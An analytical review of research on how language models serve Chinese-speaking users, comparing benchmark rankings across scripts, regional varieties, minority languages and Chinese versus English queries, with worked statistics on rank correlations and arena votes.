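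For some models, the difficulty was clearly vocabulary. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 gave similar shares of incorrect answers in both scripts, so they recognised the objects about equally often but tended to use the mainland name. Newer models did not necessarily close the gap. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the share of correct answers rose in Simplified Chinese but stayed about the same in Traditional Chinese. These models are all old now, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

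Another weakness is that the scoring treats Traditional script as a sign that the user is in Taiwan. In Hong Kong, the everyday word for pineapple is the mainland one, written in Traditional characters, but SC-TC-Bench counts it as misaligned. Some of the 34% may therefore reflect a failure to guess which Traditional-script region the researchers meant.

The second task produced the opposite preference. Lyu and colleagues gave each model a list of 20 job candidates' names, half from the mainland and half from Taiwan, and asked it to choose the person whose name suggested the best qualifications. The names came from a pool of 152 popular mainland names and 200 Taiwanese ones. A model without a regional preference would choose mainland names half the time, although Lyu and colleagues thought the ideal response was to refuse. Most models chose Taiwanese names more often. ChatGLM-2 favoured mainland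 names in every prompt language, and Taiwan-LLM did so when the prompt was in English or Simplified Chinese.

The models' original preference seems to have come partly from particular characters that are common in Taiwanese names, so it doesn't show that they preferred people from Taiwan. In a follow-up, Lyu and colleagues used only three names, each written in both Simplified and Traditional characters, and most models chose the Simplified versions more often. A model's results on regional vocabulary therefore don't predict how it will treat people from the region, and a test for users in Taiwan would need to check both.

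### Cantonese and Chinese speakers abroad

Cantonese has about 85 million speakers, most of them in Hong Kong, Macau and southern China, and Mandarin speakers can't understand it without learning it. But a collection of written queries may contain little sign of its speakers. *CantoneseLLM v2* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that people in Hong Kong use a standard written Chinese based on Mandarin for formal purposes and write Cantonese mainly in messages and on social media. Someone who speaks Cantonese at home may therefore use standard Chinese to ask an assistant about a contract. Speakers of other Chinese languages, such as Shanghainese and Hokkien, also mostly write in standard Chinese.

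Written Cantonese is also scarce. Cheng and colleagues searched thirteen years of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found 477,298 distinct Cantonese documents, of which 31,505 passed their quality checks. Text in Traditional characters doesn't make up for this shortage for Hong Kong, because they found that 49.1% of such pages centred on Taiwan and only 14.8% on Hong Kong.

The available Cantonese benchmarks are multiple-choice, which leaves out most of what an assistant does. Cheng and colleagues gave four models a mathematics problem about eggs that had been machine-translated into Cantonese. All four reached the right answer, 18 dollars, but the two smaller models reasoned in Simplified Chinese, where the Cantonese word for "only" and the word used to count eggs are written with the same character. All four models would get full marks on a multiple-choice test, but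 a user who wanted an explanation in Cantonese might be satisfied with only some of their responses.

Many Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia write in Simplified characters, so their queries can look like mainland ones. But a question about a *zuwu* concerns Singapore's public housing, so mainland rules on buying a home don't apply. SC-TC-Bench covers neither country, and Lyu and colleagues warn against extending their results there. UXBench reports scores by scenario, so it can't show whether a model serves these users worse than mainland users.

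### Minority languages

Millions of people in China speak languages that are not Chinese. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, tested 14 models on Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. Their benchmark, CMiLBench, has 24,663 questions in 17 tasks. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Language | General language and reasoning | Minority language and culture | Safety |
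|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | 44.2 | 32.1 | 50.4 |
| Mongolian | 31.7 | 19.9 | 47.7 |
| Uyghur | 46.9 | 39.1 | 56.5 |

The models did worst on the tasks about each group's own language and culture. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored highest on these tasks, with 66.8 for Tibetan, 48.2 for Mongolian and 66.1 for Uyghur. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 38.4, 28.2 and 47.5. So a model from a Chinese developer won't necessarily do well in China's other languages. The size of Gemini's lead is less certain, because a Gemini model wrote some of the culture questions and Gemini 3 Flash Preview was one of the two judges for open-ended answers.

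About 57% of CMiLBench is translated from Chinese benchmarks, including AlignBench, and the translated portion keeps the original choice of subjects. The models scored 11 to 14 points lower on knowledge questions based on minority sources than on translated ones, so a benchmark made only of translations would overstate their ability.

Even the questions from minority sources don't show what speakers of these languages want from an assistant, because they come from language exams and texts on subjects such as history, folklore and traditional medicine. A herder's question in Mongolian about a veterinary bill would be missing, as the New Year message was from C-Eval, because neither test was built from what users had asked. Zhuang, another of the languages printed on China's banknotes, is absent because Li and colleagues could not find enough good data.

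## Do models rank differently on Chinese and English queries?

The most direct evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, who compared nine models on UXBench and three English tests. They gave the models the 4,900 queries in UX Eval and the questions in Arena-Hard, WildBench and AlpacaEval, using the same settings for each. They then used UXBench's reward model to grade every answer, in both Chinese and English. Each figure below is the percentage of answers that the reward model graded as good, even for tests normally scored by comparing answers in pairs. The number in brackets is the model's rank.

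| Model | UX Eval | AlpacaEval | WildBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1% (1) | 76.2% (1) | 89.2% (1) | 88.7% (1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.8% (2) | 70.7% (4) | 82.2% (6) | 87.5% (3=) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49.7% (3) | 68.6% (6) | 83.6% (3) | 81.7% (6=) |
| Hunyuan 3 Preview | 48.8% (4) | 67.1% (7) | 80.4% (7) | 85.3% (5) |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 48.7% (5) | 71.5% (3) | 85.6% (2) | 88.3% (2) |
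| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.5% (6) | 69.1% (5) | 83.2% (4) | 87.5% (3=) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.2% (7=) | 61.6% (9) | 73.2% (9) | 81.7% (6=) |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.2% (7=) | 71.6% (2) | 82.3% (5) | 79.3% (8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.8% (9) | 65.5% (8) | 76.8% (8) | 77.1% (9) |
| **Average** | 45.9% | 69.1% | 81.8% | 84.1% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all four tests, but several other models ranked differently from test to test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was second on AlpacaEval and tied for seventh on UX Eval. DeepSeek V4 Pro was third on UX Eval and tied for sixth on Arena-Hard. Hong and colleagues describe the rankings as broadly consistent and attribute the differences to UXBench's focus on user experience.

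GPT-5.5 was also eighth on Arena-Hard, which is entirely in English, so its results don't establish that it is good in English and weak in Chinese. It tied with DeepSeek V3.2 on UX Eval, but was 10 points ahead of it on AlpacaEval, 9 points ahead on WildBench and 2 points behind on Arena-Hard. For this pair, the Arena-Hard result is closer to the result on the Chinese test than to those on the other English tests.

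The apparent home advantage in the averages by country comes from OpenAI's two models. The four Chinese models averaged 47.1% on UX Eval, against 44.9% for the five American ones. The two groups were almost level on Arena-Hard, and the American models led by 2.0 points on WildBench and 3.4 on AlpacaEval. But the three American models not made by OpenAI beat the Chinese average by between 3.5 and 5 points on every test, including UX Eval.

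### How closely do the rankings agree?

To calculate Spearman's rank correlation between two tests, take the difference d between each model's two ranks. If n models have no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

For WildBench and AlpacaEval, the squared differences add up to 24, so the correlation is 1 − 144/720 = 0.80. Tied models share the average of their places, which requires a slightly different calculation. The full set is:

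| | Arena-Hard | WildBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UX Eval | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Arena-Hard | | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| WildBench | | | 0.80 |

UX Eval, the Chinese test, has an average correlation of 0.61 with the English tests, which have an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. On these figures, UX Eval differs from the English tests only slightly more than they differ among themselves. It also agrees more closely with Arena-Hard than AlpacaEval does.

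However, this result depends heavily on GPT-5.5, which alone accounts for half of the squared differences between UX Eval and AlpacaEval. Without that model, UX Eval, the Chinese test, looks clearly different from the English tests. Its correlations with them are 0.63, 0.67 and 0.71, while those among the English tests rise to 0.77, 0.92 and 0.90.

Correlating the scores instead of the ranks gives the opposite result. Pearson's correlation averages 0.74 between UX Eval and the English tests and 0.71 among the English tests, so the Chinese test doesn't stand out by this measure.

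Nine models are too few to tell which of these readings is right. A standard approximation gives the correlation of 0.73 a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. UXBench also shows how a small selection can mislead. The rank correlation between UX Eval and UX Recovery, the task of replying to a complaint, is only 0.06 across these nine models but 0.65 across all 26 that Hong and colleagues tested.

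The selection also leaves out many of the strongest models on UX Eval. Those ranked second to sixth in the full list (GLM-5.1, GLM-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-Plus) have no scores on the English tests, and four of the five are Chinese. Adding these models would lower the correlations if they did much worse in English, and would probably raise the correlations if they did equally well.

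Many of the differences in rank also come from very small differences in score. The top four models on Arena-Hard are within 1.2 points of each other, but with 500 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. On AlpacaEval, only 3 points separate second place from sixth. Another set of questions chosen in the same way could easily produce a different order. Chance is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.5's result on UX Eval, where it scored 8.5 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro across 4,900 queries.

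### Why is the average so much lower on UXBench?

On average, 84.1% of the models' answers were good on Arena-Hard and 45.9% on UX Eval. The tests differ in several ways besides Chinese cultural content, so the 38-point drop does not show how much harder that content is for the models.

The most important difference is the choice of queries. Every UX Eval query had already produced an answer that a user disliked, and none of the English tests was built this way. If researchers tested models on English queries from an assistant's logs whose answers users had disliked, the average would presumably fall too. Hong and colleagues attribute the low scores to "failure-prone user queries". Most UX Eval cases also continue an earlier conversation, while Arena-Hard's prompts stand alone.

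The grader makes the averages still harder to interpret. The models scored 15 points higher on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval, even though Arena-Hard's prompts were chosen to be demanding and specialised, while many of AlpacaEval's are simple. The reward model was trained on the reactions of Chinese assistant users, and it may miss errors in code. Or it may score everyday answers more strictly, because its training data contains more examples of what people dislike in them. Since the same grader produced a 15-point gap between two English tests, a gap between a Chinese test and an English one may have little to do with culture.

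Using one grader also limits what the rankings can show, because the questions changed from test to test but the grader's preferences did not. Suppose users in China dislike a model's long introductions and users in America don't mind them. A grader trained on Chinese feedback would penalise the introductions in both languages, so the model's rank might hardly change even though the two groups disagree about it. The comparison therefore provides some evidence about the effect of query language, but very little about whether Chinese and American users prefer different models.

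The choice of grader can affect rankings more than the choice of questions. GPT-5.2 moved from last to first of these nine models when Hong and colleagues used it as the judge for UX Eval. Researchers need to ask users in China to find out whether they prefer different models.

### Votes from users in China

*FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena that does this. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence opened it in late September 2024 and advertised it on WeChat, Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and other social media to reach people outside the technology industry. Visitors vote on pairs of unnamed models, as on Chatbot Arena. By March 2025, the site had collected tens of thousands of valid votes.

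The prompts were much less technical than those in Arena-Hard. In a hand-labelled sample of about 2,000, 68.0% were requests for information, 13.5% were writing tasks, 8.0% concerned programming and only 1.7% concerned mathematics. Some prompts may not reflect what visitors wanted to know, because the site offers newcomers a random selection of ready-made prompts.

These were the ten highest-ranked text models in March 2025, among those with enough votes:

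| Model | Developer's country | Score | 95% margin | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | US | 1149 | +12 / −13 | 3,207 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | China | 1135 | +10 / −11 | 3,092 |
| Nanbeige2-Turbo | China | 1132 | +11 / −12 | 3,494 |
| GLM-4-Plus | China | 1125 | +14 / −11 | 2,103 |
| Yi-Lightning | China | 1113 | +11 / −13 | 2,306 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 1095 | +12 / −12 | 4,344 |
| Hunyuan-Turbo | China | 1091 | +13 / −13 | 2,091 |
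| o1-preview | US | 1075 | +10 / −10 | 3,115 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | US | 1070 | +12 / −12 | 3,263 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | US | 1045 | +12 / −8 | 3,645 |

Six of the top ten models are Chinese, but this is weaker evidence of a local preference than it seems, because Zheng and colleagues mainly included models from Chinese companies. A site with more Chinese models will tend to have more of them in its top ten, even if its visitors have no preference.

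The order of the American models is more informative. OpenAI's o1-mini finished 75 points above o1-preview, a larger and slower model. On Arena's usual scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, a 75-point lead means winning about 61% of the time. Zheng and colleagues found that their visitors strongly preferred models that answered quickly, which may have lowered o1-preview's score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, which were among the strongest in English, did not reach the top ten.

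Even so, the visitors didn't see large differences between the leading models. On the same scale, o1-mini would beat tenth-placed Gemini 1.5 Pro about 65% of the time. Zheng and colleagues suggest that most recent models can answer ordinary requests for information or writing help correctly or usefully, so these requests reveal little difference between them.

The same site ranked models differently on image questions. Two versions of GPT-4o came first and second, Tencent's Hunyuan-Vision came third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came sixth. This suggests that visitors had no general objection to Claude's answers, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had only 194 votes in the image ranking.

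FlagEval-Arena's visitors also chose a tie or "both bad" less often, in 14.9% of votes compared with 35.9% in a sample from Chatbot Arena. Zheng and colleagues think the most likely reason is that FlagEval-Arena lets people say that one answer is slightly better or much better. The gap shouldn't be read as a cultural difference, because voters on the two sites had different options.

There may be a real difference in how much formatting matters for Chinese and English queries. Zheng and colleagues estimated how strongly an answer's length and layout were associated with votes, and compared the results with published estimates from Chatbot Arena data. A larger estimate means a stronger association with winning.

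| Feature of the answer | Chatbot Arena | FlagEval-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.191 | 0.231 |
| Headings | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| Lists | 0.010 | 0.077 |
| Bold text | −0.001 | 0.170 |

Length mattered on both sites, but bold text was associated with winning only on the Chinese one. After Zheng and colleagues adjusted for these features, the scores moved closer together. GLM-4-Plus and Hunyuan-Turbo shared first place, and o1-mini fell to joint third.

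The figures don't prove that Chinese users like bold text more. Zheng and colleagues found that the well-formatted answers they looked at also tended to be more complete, so visitors may have voted for the content. The two sites also had different models and questions. A fairer test would show visitors in both countries the same answers, with and without the formatting.

### Chinese prompts on Arena

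FlagEval-Arena and Chatbot Arena have different visitors and models, so differences between their rankings may not come from language alone. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids some of this problem by ranking models separately for prompts in different languages. Zheng and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 was missing from the leading models on FlagEval-Arena, as it was in Arena's Chinese ranking at the time. So advertising on WeChat, or the large number of Chinese models on FlagEval-Arena, can't fully explain its absence. But they do not give the scores or the number of votes, so it is unclear how far Claude 3.5 fell or how certain its position was.

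A ranking for a single language needs many votes to be useful. LMArena (2025), which describes votes cast between April and July 2025, reports that visitors used more than 100 languages and that slightly more than half of the recent data was in English, down from 77% in January 2024. It released 140,000 of the April to July conversations. If 5% of them were in Chinese, as in early 2024, there would be 7,000. Each conversation involves two models, so if they were spread equally across 50 models, each model would have 280 votes.

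A score based on so few votes would be imprecise, as LMArena's French ranking shows. In December 2025, that ranking had 52,096 votes on French prompts for 178 models, and a model with 282 votes had a margin of ±38 points. As a result, any of 27 models could have been the best in French.

More votes would shrink the margin of error only slowly, since halving it takes four times as many. In the French data, a model with 425 votes had a margin of ±31 points. At that rate, detecting a real 20-point difference between two models, equivalent to a 53% win rate, would take about 2,000 votes for each. FlagEval-Arena's leading models had that many, but smaller models in a language ranking often don't.

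Anyone can now compare Arena's Chinese and English rankings, because Arena has published the full history of its leaderboards by category. The collection covers hundreds of models, so a correlation between the two languages could be far more precise than one from nine models. It would also be more current than the UXBench comparison, since Arena added GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to its text ranking in September 2026, while Hong and colleagues tested models from earlier in the year.

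The raw correlation between the Chinese and English rankings would not be enough, because sampling error lowers any correlation and two rankings based on few votes will disagree even if the visitors' preferences are identical. One way to allow for this is to split the English votes into random groups, each as large as the Chinese one, and rank the models separately in each. If the English rankings correlate with one another at 0.90, a Chinese–English correlation of 0.88 would be little evidence of a difference, while 0.60 would suggest a real one.

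Researchers would also have to compare rankings from the same date, because Arena changed which votes it counts in May 2026. It began to include votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. These chats contain longer and harder prompts, with more coding. Arena found that people in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier replies came from the same company, and it now corrects for both. If Chinese-speaking visitors use these chats more or less often than English-speaking ones, part of the difference between the two rankings will come from the mix of tasks.

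The published data include versions with and without an adjustment for style, and the results from FlagEval-Arena are a good reason to compare both. If the Chinese and English rankings differ only without the adjustment, formatting is probably part of the cause. Even a clear difference would apply only to people who write in Chinese on an American website, including those in Taiwan or Singapore.

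### The Hong Kong rankings

Li, Jiang and Liu (2025), researchers at the University of Hong Kong and Xi'an Jiaotong University, found that different models ranked first in English and Chinese. Their study in *AI Development and Innovation* tested 16 models in English and 14 in Chinese, all from before July 2024. In English, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo came first, followed by Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and Baidu's Ernie-Bot 4 came fifth. In Chinese, Ernie-Bot 4 came first and GPT-4 Turbo second.

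The overall score had three parts. Nine experts decided how much each should count, and the average of their answers produced these weights:

- **Language proficiency (40.56%):** answering questions, writing, summarising, translation and role play
- **Subject knowledge (32.22%):** school and university questions with a correct answer
- **Safety and responsibility (27.22%):** responses to harmful or misleading requests

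The language tasks are the most relevant to user queries. Many of their prompts came from a survey of people who use language models, and people graded the answers on a seven-point scale. On these tasks, GPT-4 Turbo ranked first in both Chinese and English. GPT-4 came second in Chinese, with Ernie-Bot 4 close behind.

Ernie-Bot 4 ranked first overall mainly because of its subject knowledge. A 5-point lead there adds 1.6 points to the total, enough to offset a deficit of almost 4 points in language. The Chinese subject questions came from the 2023 high school entrance exams in different parts of China, exams at leading universities and the exam benchmark CMMLU. So the top-ranked model changed on the kind of test that UXBench and AlignBench were meant to improve on.

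Results still varied somewhat among the language tasks. On basic ones, such as summaries and simple questions, the graders rated Ernie-Bot 4 about as good as the two GPT-4 models. On role play and simulated social situations, OpenAI's models took the first three places, even though those tasks depend on social conventions, which might have favoured a model made in China.

HKU Business School's *Natural Language Proficiency Ranking (LLM-as-a-judge)* repeated part of the Chinese test with a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 Turbo as the grader, comparing the 14 models' answers in pairs on four of the language tasks. Li and colleagues report that the ranking was largely similar to the one from human graders. That makes it less likely that the human result depended on a few unusual graders, although the check is imperfect because an OpenAI model was judging other OpenAI models.

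The Chinese and English rankings are also less comparable than they look. They used different questions and different graders, with 12 people with doctorates grading the English answers and 15 people with at least a master's degree grading the Chinese ones. The model lists differed too. Llama 2 did not support Chinese, so the researchers replaced it with a version that Baidu had adapted. HKU Business School's *General LLMs* lists the original at 70 billion parameters and the replacement at 7 billion, so the replacement would probably have done worse in any language.

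The school's list of general language models still consists of systems from that period, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. Its newer Chinese rankings test other abilities. *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, tests reasoning about images as well as text. GPT-5 with extended thinking came first with 91% accuracy, ahead of GPT-4.1 with 90%. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model, was joint fourth with 85%.

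### Chinese tests that disagree with each other

On UXBench's UX Eval, GPT-5 ranked 24th of 26 models, with 34.7% of its answers rated good. This rank isn't directly comparable with its rank on the image test because the two lists contain different models. But GPT-5 clearly understood enough Chinese to answer difficult questions about images, so its low UX Eval score must reflect something other than its general ability in Chinese, such as its manner of answering, its knowledge of everyday life in China or the grader's preferences.

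The same two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, share the top score of 94 in another Chinese ranking, Artificial Analysis' *Chinese Language* page, which reports results from the company's multilingual reasoning tests. The top five models all come from Anthropic and Google. On UX Eval, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 44.3%. On UX Recovery, Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score of all 26 models, 12.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 9.2%.

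## Why would a model do better in one market than in another?

An assistant's score on Chinese user queries can reflect its local knowledge, its handling of Chinese, how well its answers suit users' tastes, and political restrictions on what it will discuss. To separate these causes, researchers have to change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
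| Local knowledge | Whether the question is about China | The language and the grading |
| Handling of Chinese | The language of the question | What the question asks |
| Taste | Who judges the answers | The questions and the answers |
| Political restrictions | Whether the topic is restricted | The language and the type of request |

Each comparison also needs at least two models. If switching to Chinese lowers every model's score by five points, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only if the switch affects some models more than others, which statisticians call an interaction.

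### Local knowledge

A fire safety inspector in China has to know Chinese regulations, which foreign models may have met less often in training. Hong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *QualBench*, collected 17,298 questions from 24 professional exams in mainland China and gave them to five Chinese models and four foreign ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, came first with 75.3%. GPT-4o came second with 61.6%, but the gap between them depended heavily on the field:

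| Field | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fire safety | 78.6% | 58.3% |
| Economics and finance | 77.5% | 58.2% |
| Banking and insurance | 82.5% | 66.5% |
| Production safety | 77.0% | 63.5% |
| Civil engineering | 63.1% | 53.2% |
| Oil and gas | 71.8% | 73.8% |

Oil and gas was the only field in which GPT-4o did better. A difference in local knowledge would produce roughly this pattern, because fire codes and banking rules are national, while drilling depends largely on the same physics everywhere.

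Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4o could also come from memorised exam papers. Some of the papers are up to ten years old, and the researchers warn that Chinese models may have seen the questions in training. The results by question format are also hard to explain by knowledge alone. Qwen2.5-7B led by 26 points on questions with several correct options and by 16 points on those with one, but the models tied at 74% on true-or-false questions. Guessing narrows the gap on true-or-false questions, but if the single-answer questions had four options, it should shrink a 16-point lead only to about 10 points. The true-or-false questions may have needed less local knowledge, or GPT-4o may have had trouble with the other formats.

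These results are better evidence about Qwen2.5 than about Chinese models in general. GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 both outscored the four Chinese models other than Qwen2.5, although the QualBench abstract describes Chinese models as consistently better than foreign ones. The Chinese models averaged 54.0%, or 48.7% without Qwen2.5, and the foreign models averaged 48.0%.

A single model also accounts for the Chinese lead in a more recent professional test. In *PetroBench* (2026), which covers petroleum engineering, four Chinese models averaged 50.3% on multiple-choice questions and four foreign models averaged 46.7%. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.3%, so the other three Chinese models averaged about 45%. On short written answers, the foreign models scored higher, with 8.03 points to the Chinese models' 7.48.

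Chinese models have a clearer lead on traditional culture. *The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six Chinese models and four American ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 629 questions about subjects such as history, poetry and opera. The Chinese models led by about 8 points overall, with leads of 6.5 points on multiple-choice questions, 10.7 on fill-in-the-blank questions and 16.4 on short-answer questions.

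Again, some of this lead could come from memory of the test. The questions come from material for a university quiz that was online by 2018, and Kimi K2 answered all 600 multiple-choice and fill-in questions correctly. The lead on short answers is about five questions out of 29, and strict marking may explain part of it. Both graders failed Claude's answer on the origin of the imperial calendar for being too brief, though they identified nothing false in it, so the knowledge score partly reflects their view of how long an answer should be.

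A model's lead also depends on the kind of knowledge tested. *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025) scored models from 1 to 10 on five types of question about China, with 30 questions of each type. DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4o by 1.2 points on questions about language, such as proverbs and slang, and by 0.6 on questions about Chinese people, places and things. It was 0.2 ahead on everyday common sense and 0.1 behind on questions of opinion.

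Models from Chinese developers may have no advantage on questions about everyday customs. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,696 questions, written in English, about life in 45 countries and regions. On the harder version of the questions about East Asia, GPT-4o scored 64.6%, while the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 61.3% and 58.8%. But about 40% of those questions were about Japan or South Korea, so the result applies only partly to China.

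Scores on tests of general factual knowledge don't divide neatly by country either. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports results on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions in English. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 57.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (46.2%) and GPT-5.4 (45.3%) but well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro (75.6%). GLM-5.1 scored only 38.1% but came second on UX Eval, so a model evidently doesn't need broad factual recall in English to do well there.

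*Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) introduced a similar test in Chinese and tested more than 40 models with it. Comparing a model's scores on the Chinese and English tests can't isolate the effect of local knowledge, because both the facts and the language change. The same problem affects *MAD-Fact* (2025), which reports that three Chinese models gave the most factually reliable long answers on a Chinese test, and that GPT-4 Turbo did worse on that test than on an English one. GPT-4 Turbo could have been less accurate on the Chinese topics in any language, or less accurate when writing about them in Chinese.

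In UXBench, which is closer to everyday use, Hong and colleagues noticed that Chinese models did better on queries that needed specialised local information. They found this by reading examples and gave no counts, so it is unclear how many queries this affected.

Even a real gap in local knowledge may have little effect on an average. Suppose 16% of a test's questions depend on knowledge of China, as in the rough estimate for AlignBench. An 8-point gap on those questions, like the one for traditional culture, would change the overall score by

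0.16 × 8 = 1.3 points.

GPT-5.5 scored 8.5 points below DeepSeek V4 Pro on UX Eval. If local questions made up 16% of that test too, GPT-5.5 would have to trail by 53 points on those questions for local knowledge alone to explain the result. Their share of UX Eval could be higher, but it would have to be much higher for a gap of ordinary size to explain the result.

### Handling the language

The simplest way to test a model's Chinese is to translate a question and change nothing else. Chiu and colleagues did this for the 149 CulturalBench questions about mainland China, Taiwan and Hong Kong. Three native speakers translated them into Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and Cantonese respectively. In the easy version, the model picks one of four options. In the hard version, it judges each option true or false and earns a point only if all four judgements are right.

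| Version and model | English | Chinese | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, GPT-4o | 90.6% | 87.9% | 4 |
| Easy, Qwen2.5-72B | 85.9% | 79.9% | 9 |
| Hard, GPT-4o | 62.4% | 57.0% | 8 |
| Hard, Qwen2.5-72B | 55.7% | 52.3% | 5 |

GPT-4o and Qwen, the Chinese model, both did slightly worse in Chinese. Switching to Chinese gave Qwen no consistent advantage. Its score dropped by five more questions than GPT-4o's on the easy version and by three fewer on the hard one. GPT-4o scored higher throughout.

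Guo and colleagues found the opposite effect, with models generally answering CARE's questions about China better in Chinese than in English. However, native speakers had written most of those questions in Chinese, and the researchers then translated them into English. In both studies, models did better in the language most of the questions were originally written in, so translation itself may be lowering the scores. Bilingual writers could test this by writing half the questions in each language and translating each half into the other language.

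The advantage of Chinese in CARE was especially large for proverbs and slang, which often lose meaning in translation, and smaller for everyday common sense. Guo and colleagues suggest that people rarely write down what everyone around them already knows. One of their questions is whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film or the trailers start. For questions like this, English web searches found more useful pages than Chinese searches did, perhaps because newcomers to China are more likely to ask them. A model may therefore have learned some facts about daily life in China from English text.

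Newer models vary more in how their scores change between languages. *BrainBench* (2026) tested models on the same common-sense questions in English and Chinese, and the average score fell from 66.6% in English to 64.0% in Chinese. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning scored 8.3 points lower in Chinese, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6.0 points higher and reached 83.3%, the highest score of any model in either language. Both models are American, so the developer's country is a poor guide to how well a model performs in Chinese.

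Claude Opus 4.6 finished behind nine Chinese models on UX Eval. Its result on BrainBench makes weak Chinese an unlikely explanation. The model could still write Chinese that users find unnatural, because solving BrainBench's puzzles requires comprehension more than style.

An interaction can reverse a ranking even when the changes in score are small. Huang, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *MCEval*, tested two models on questions about stereotypes in 13 languages. One question asks whether people avoid a shop in a Mexican neighbourhood because they might be forced to buy drugs, and the correct answer is no. These are the results for the questions associated with Chinese culture, with the number of correct answers worked out from the published scores:

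| Model | English | Chinese | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.854 (105 of 123) | 0.813 (100 of 123) | −5 answers |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.805 (99 of 123) | 0.854 (105 of 123) | +6 answers |

Llama led by 0.049 in English and trailed by 0.041 in Chinese. The interaction is the difference between the two leads:

(0.854 − 0.805) − (0.813 − 0.854) = 0.09.

A reader would choose Llama from the English scores alone and DeepSeek from the Chinese scores alone, but this reversal depends on 11 answers. If the four scores were independent, the interaction of 0.09 would have a standard error of about 0.07, so it could easily be due to chance. The 123 questions also consist of 41 sets of three closely related questions, and each model answered them only once, at a setting that makes its answers vary.

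Huang and colleagues also asked the models whether certain actions respect Chinese customs, such as giving a clock as a birthday present (it does not, because clocks are considered unlucky gifts). With the switch to Chinese, Llama answered one fewer of these 147 questions correctly and DeepSeek one more, for an interaction of 0.014. The models date from around the start of 2025, so neither result is a good guide to current models.

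### Taste

Two answers can contain the same facts in equally good Chinese and still please different people. Neither UXBench nor CARE compares users in China with users elsewhere, but both give some idea of what Chinese users like.

Hong and colleagues read UXBench cases in which two models answered the same query and the reward model accepted only one answer. The opening sentence often seemed to matter. For example, "You are right. What I said earlier was inaccurate" sounded more natural than "Thank you for pointing that out. My previous response contained an error." The accepted answers also tended to respond to needs the user hadn't stated, use the earlier conversation without inventing details, and give practical advice instead of excessive warnings.

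These examples suggest hypotheses, but the researchers did not count how often each feature appeared or change only the openings of the answers. A model that opens naturally may also give better advice. In a separate experiment on 1,000 queries, four different sets of general instructions made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. This suggests that a simple instruction about manner may not change the score much, though openings could still matter.

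The replies to complaints in UX Recovery show a similar pattern. About 46% of the models' replies relied mainly on an apology, while fewer than 4% went straight to correcting the mistake. The GPT models did relatively badly and tended to explain what had gone wrong, while the Claude models did better and more often agreed with the complaint or made a joke. One reply began by calling the user "buddy" and taking the blame. An American user might enjoy that reply, while a Chinese user might find it too familiar.

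Many of the preferences in UXBench are probably common to users everywhere. Verbosity, incomplete answers and misunderstood requests caused most of the dislikes. Only 2% of the disliked answers had the wrong emotional tone, which is where a cultural difference would seem most likely. But people who all dislike long answers can still disagree about how long is too long, so the labels don't show whether users elsewhere would dislike the same answers.

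Evidence from China doesn't show a single preferred length either. In UXBench, disliked answers averaged 836 characters and liked ones 748, while longer answers tended to win votes on FlagEval-Arena. The Yuanbao users in UXBench reacted to one answer while trying to get something done, whereas FlagEval-Arena visitors compared two answers side by side, where extra detail may look more impressive.

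Tastes also vary within a market. Hong and colleagues asked five models to infer a user's likely knowledge, mood and goal before predicting whether that person had liked an answer. This improved the models' predictions by an average of 4.5 percentage points. When asking a medical question, an expert and a beginner in Shanghai may want answers that differ more than those wanted by a beginner in Shanghai and a beginner in Chicago.

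CARE has more direct judgements, from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese who rated nine models' answers to questions about culture from 1 to 10. In a check on 75 of the Chinese questions, two sets of raters agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.89. The researchers had left out highly controversial topics, which made agreement more likely.

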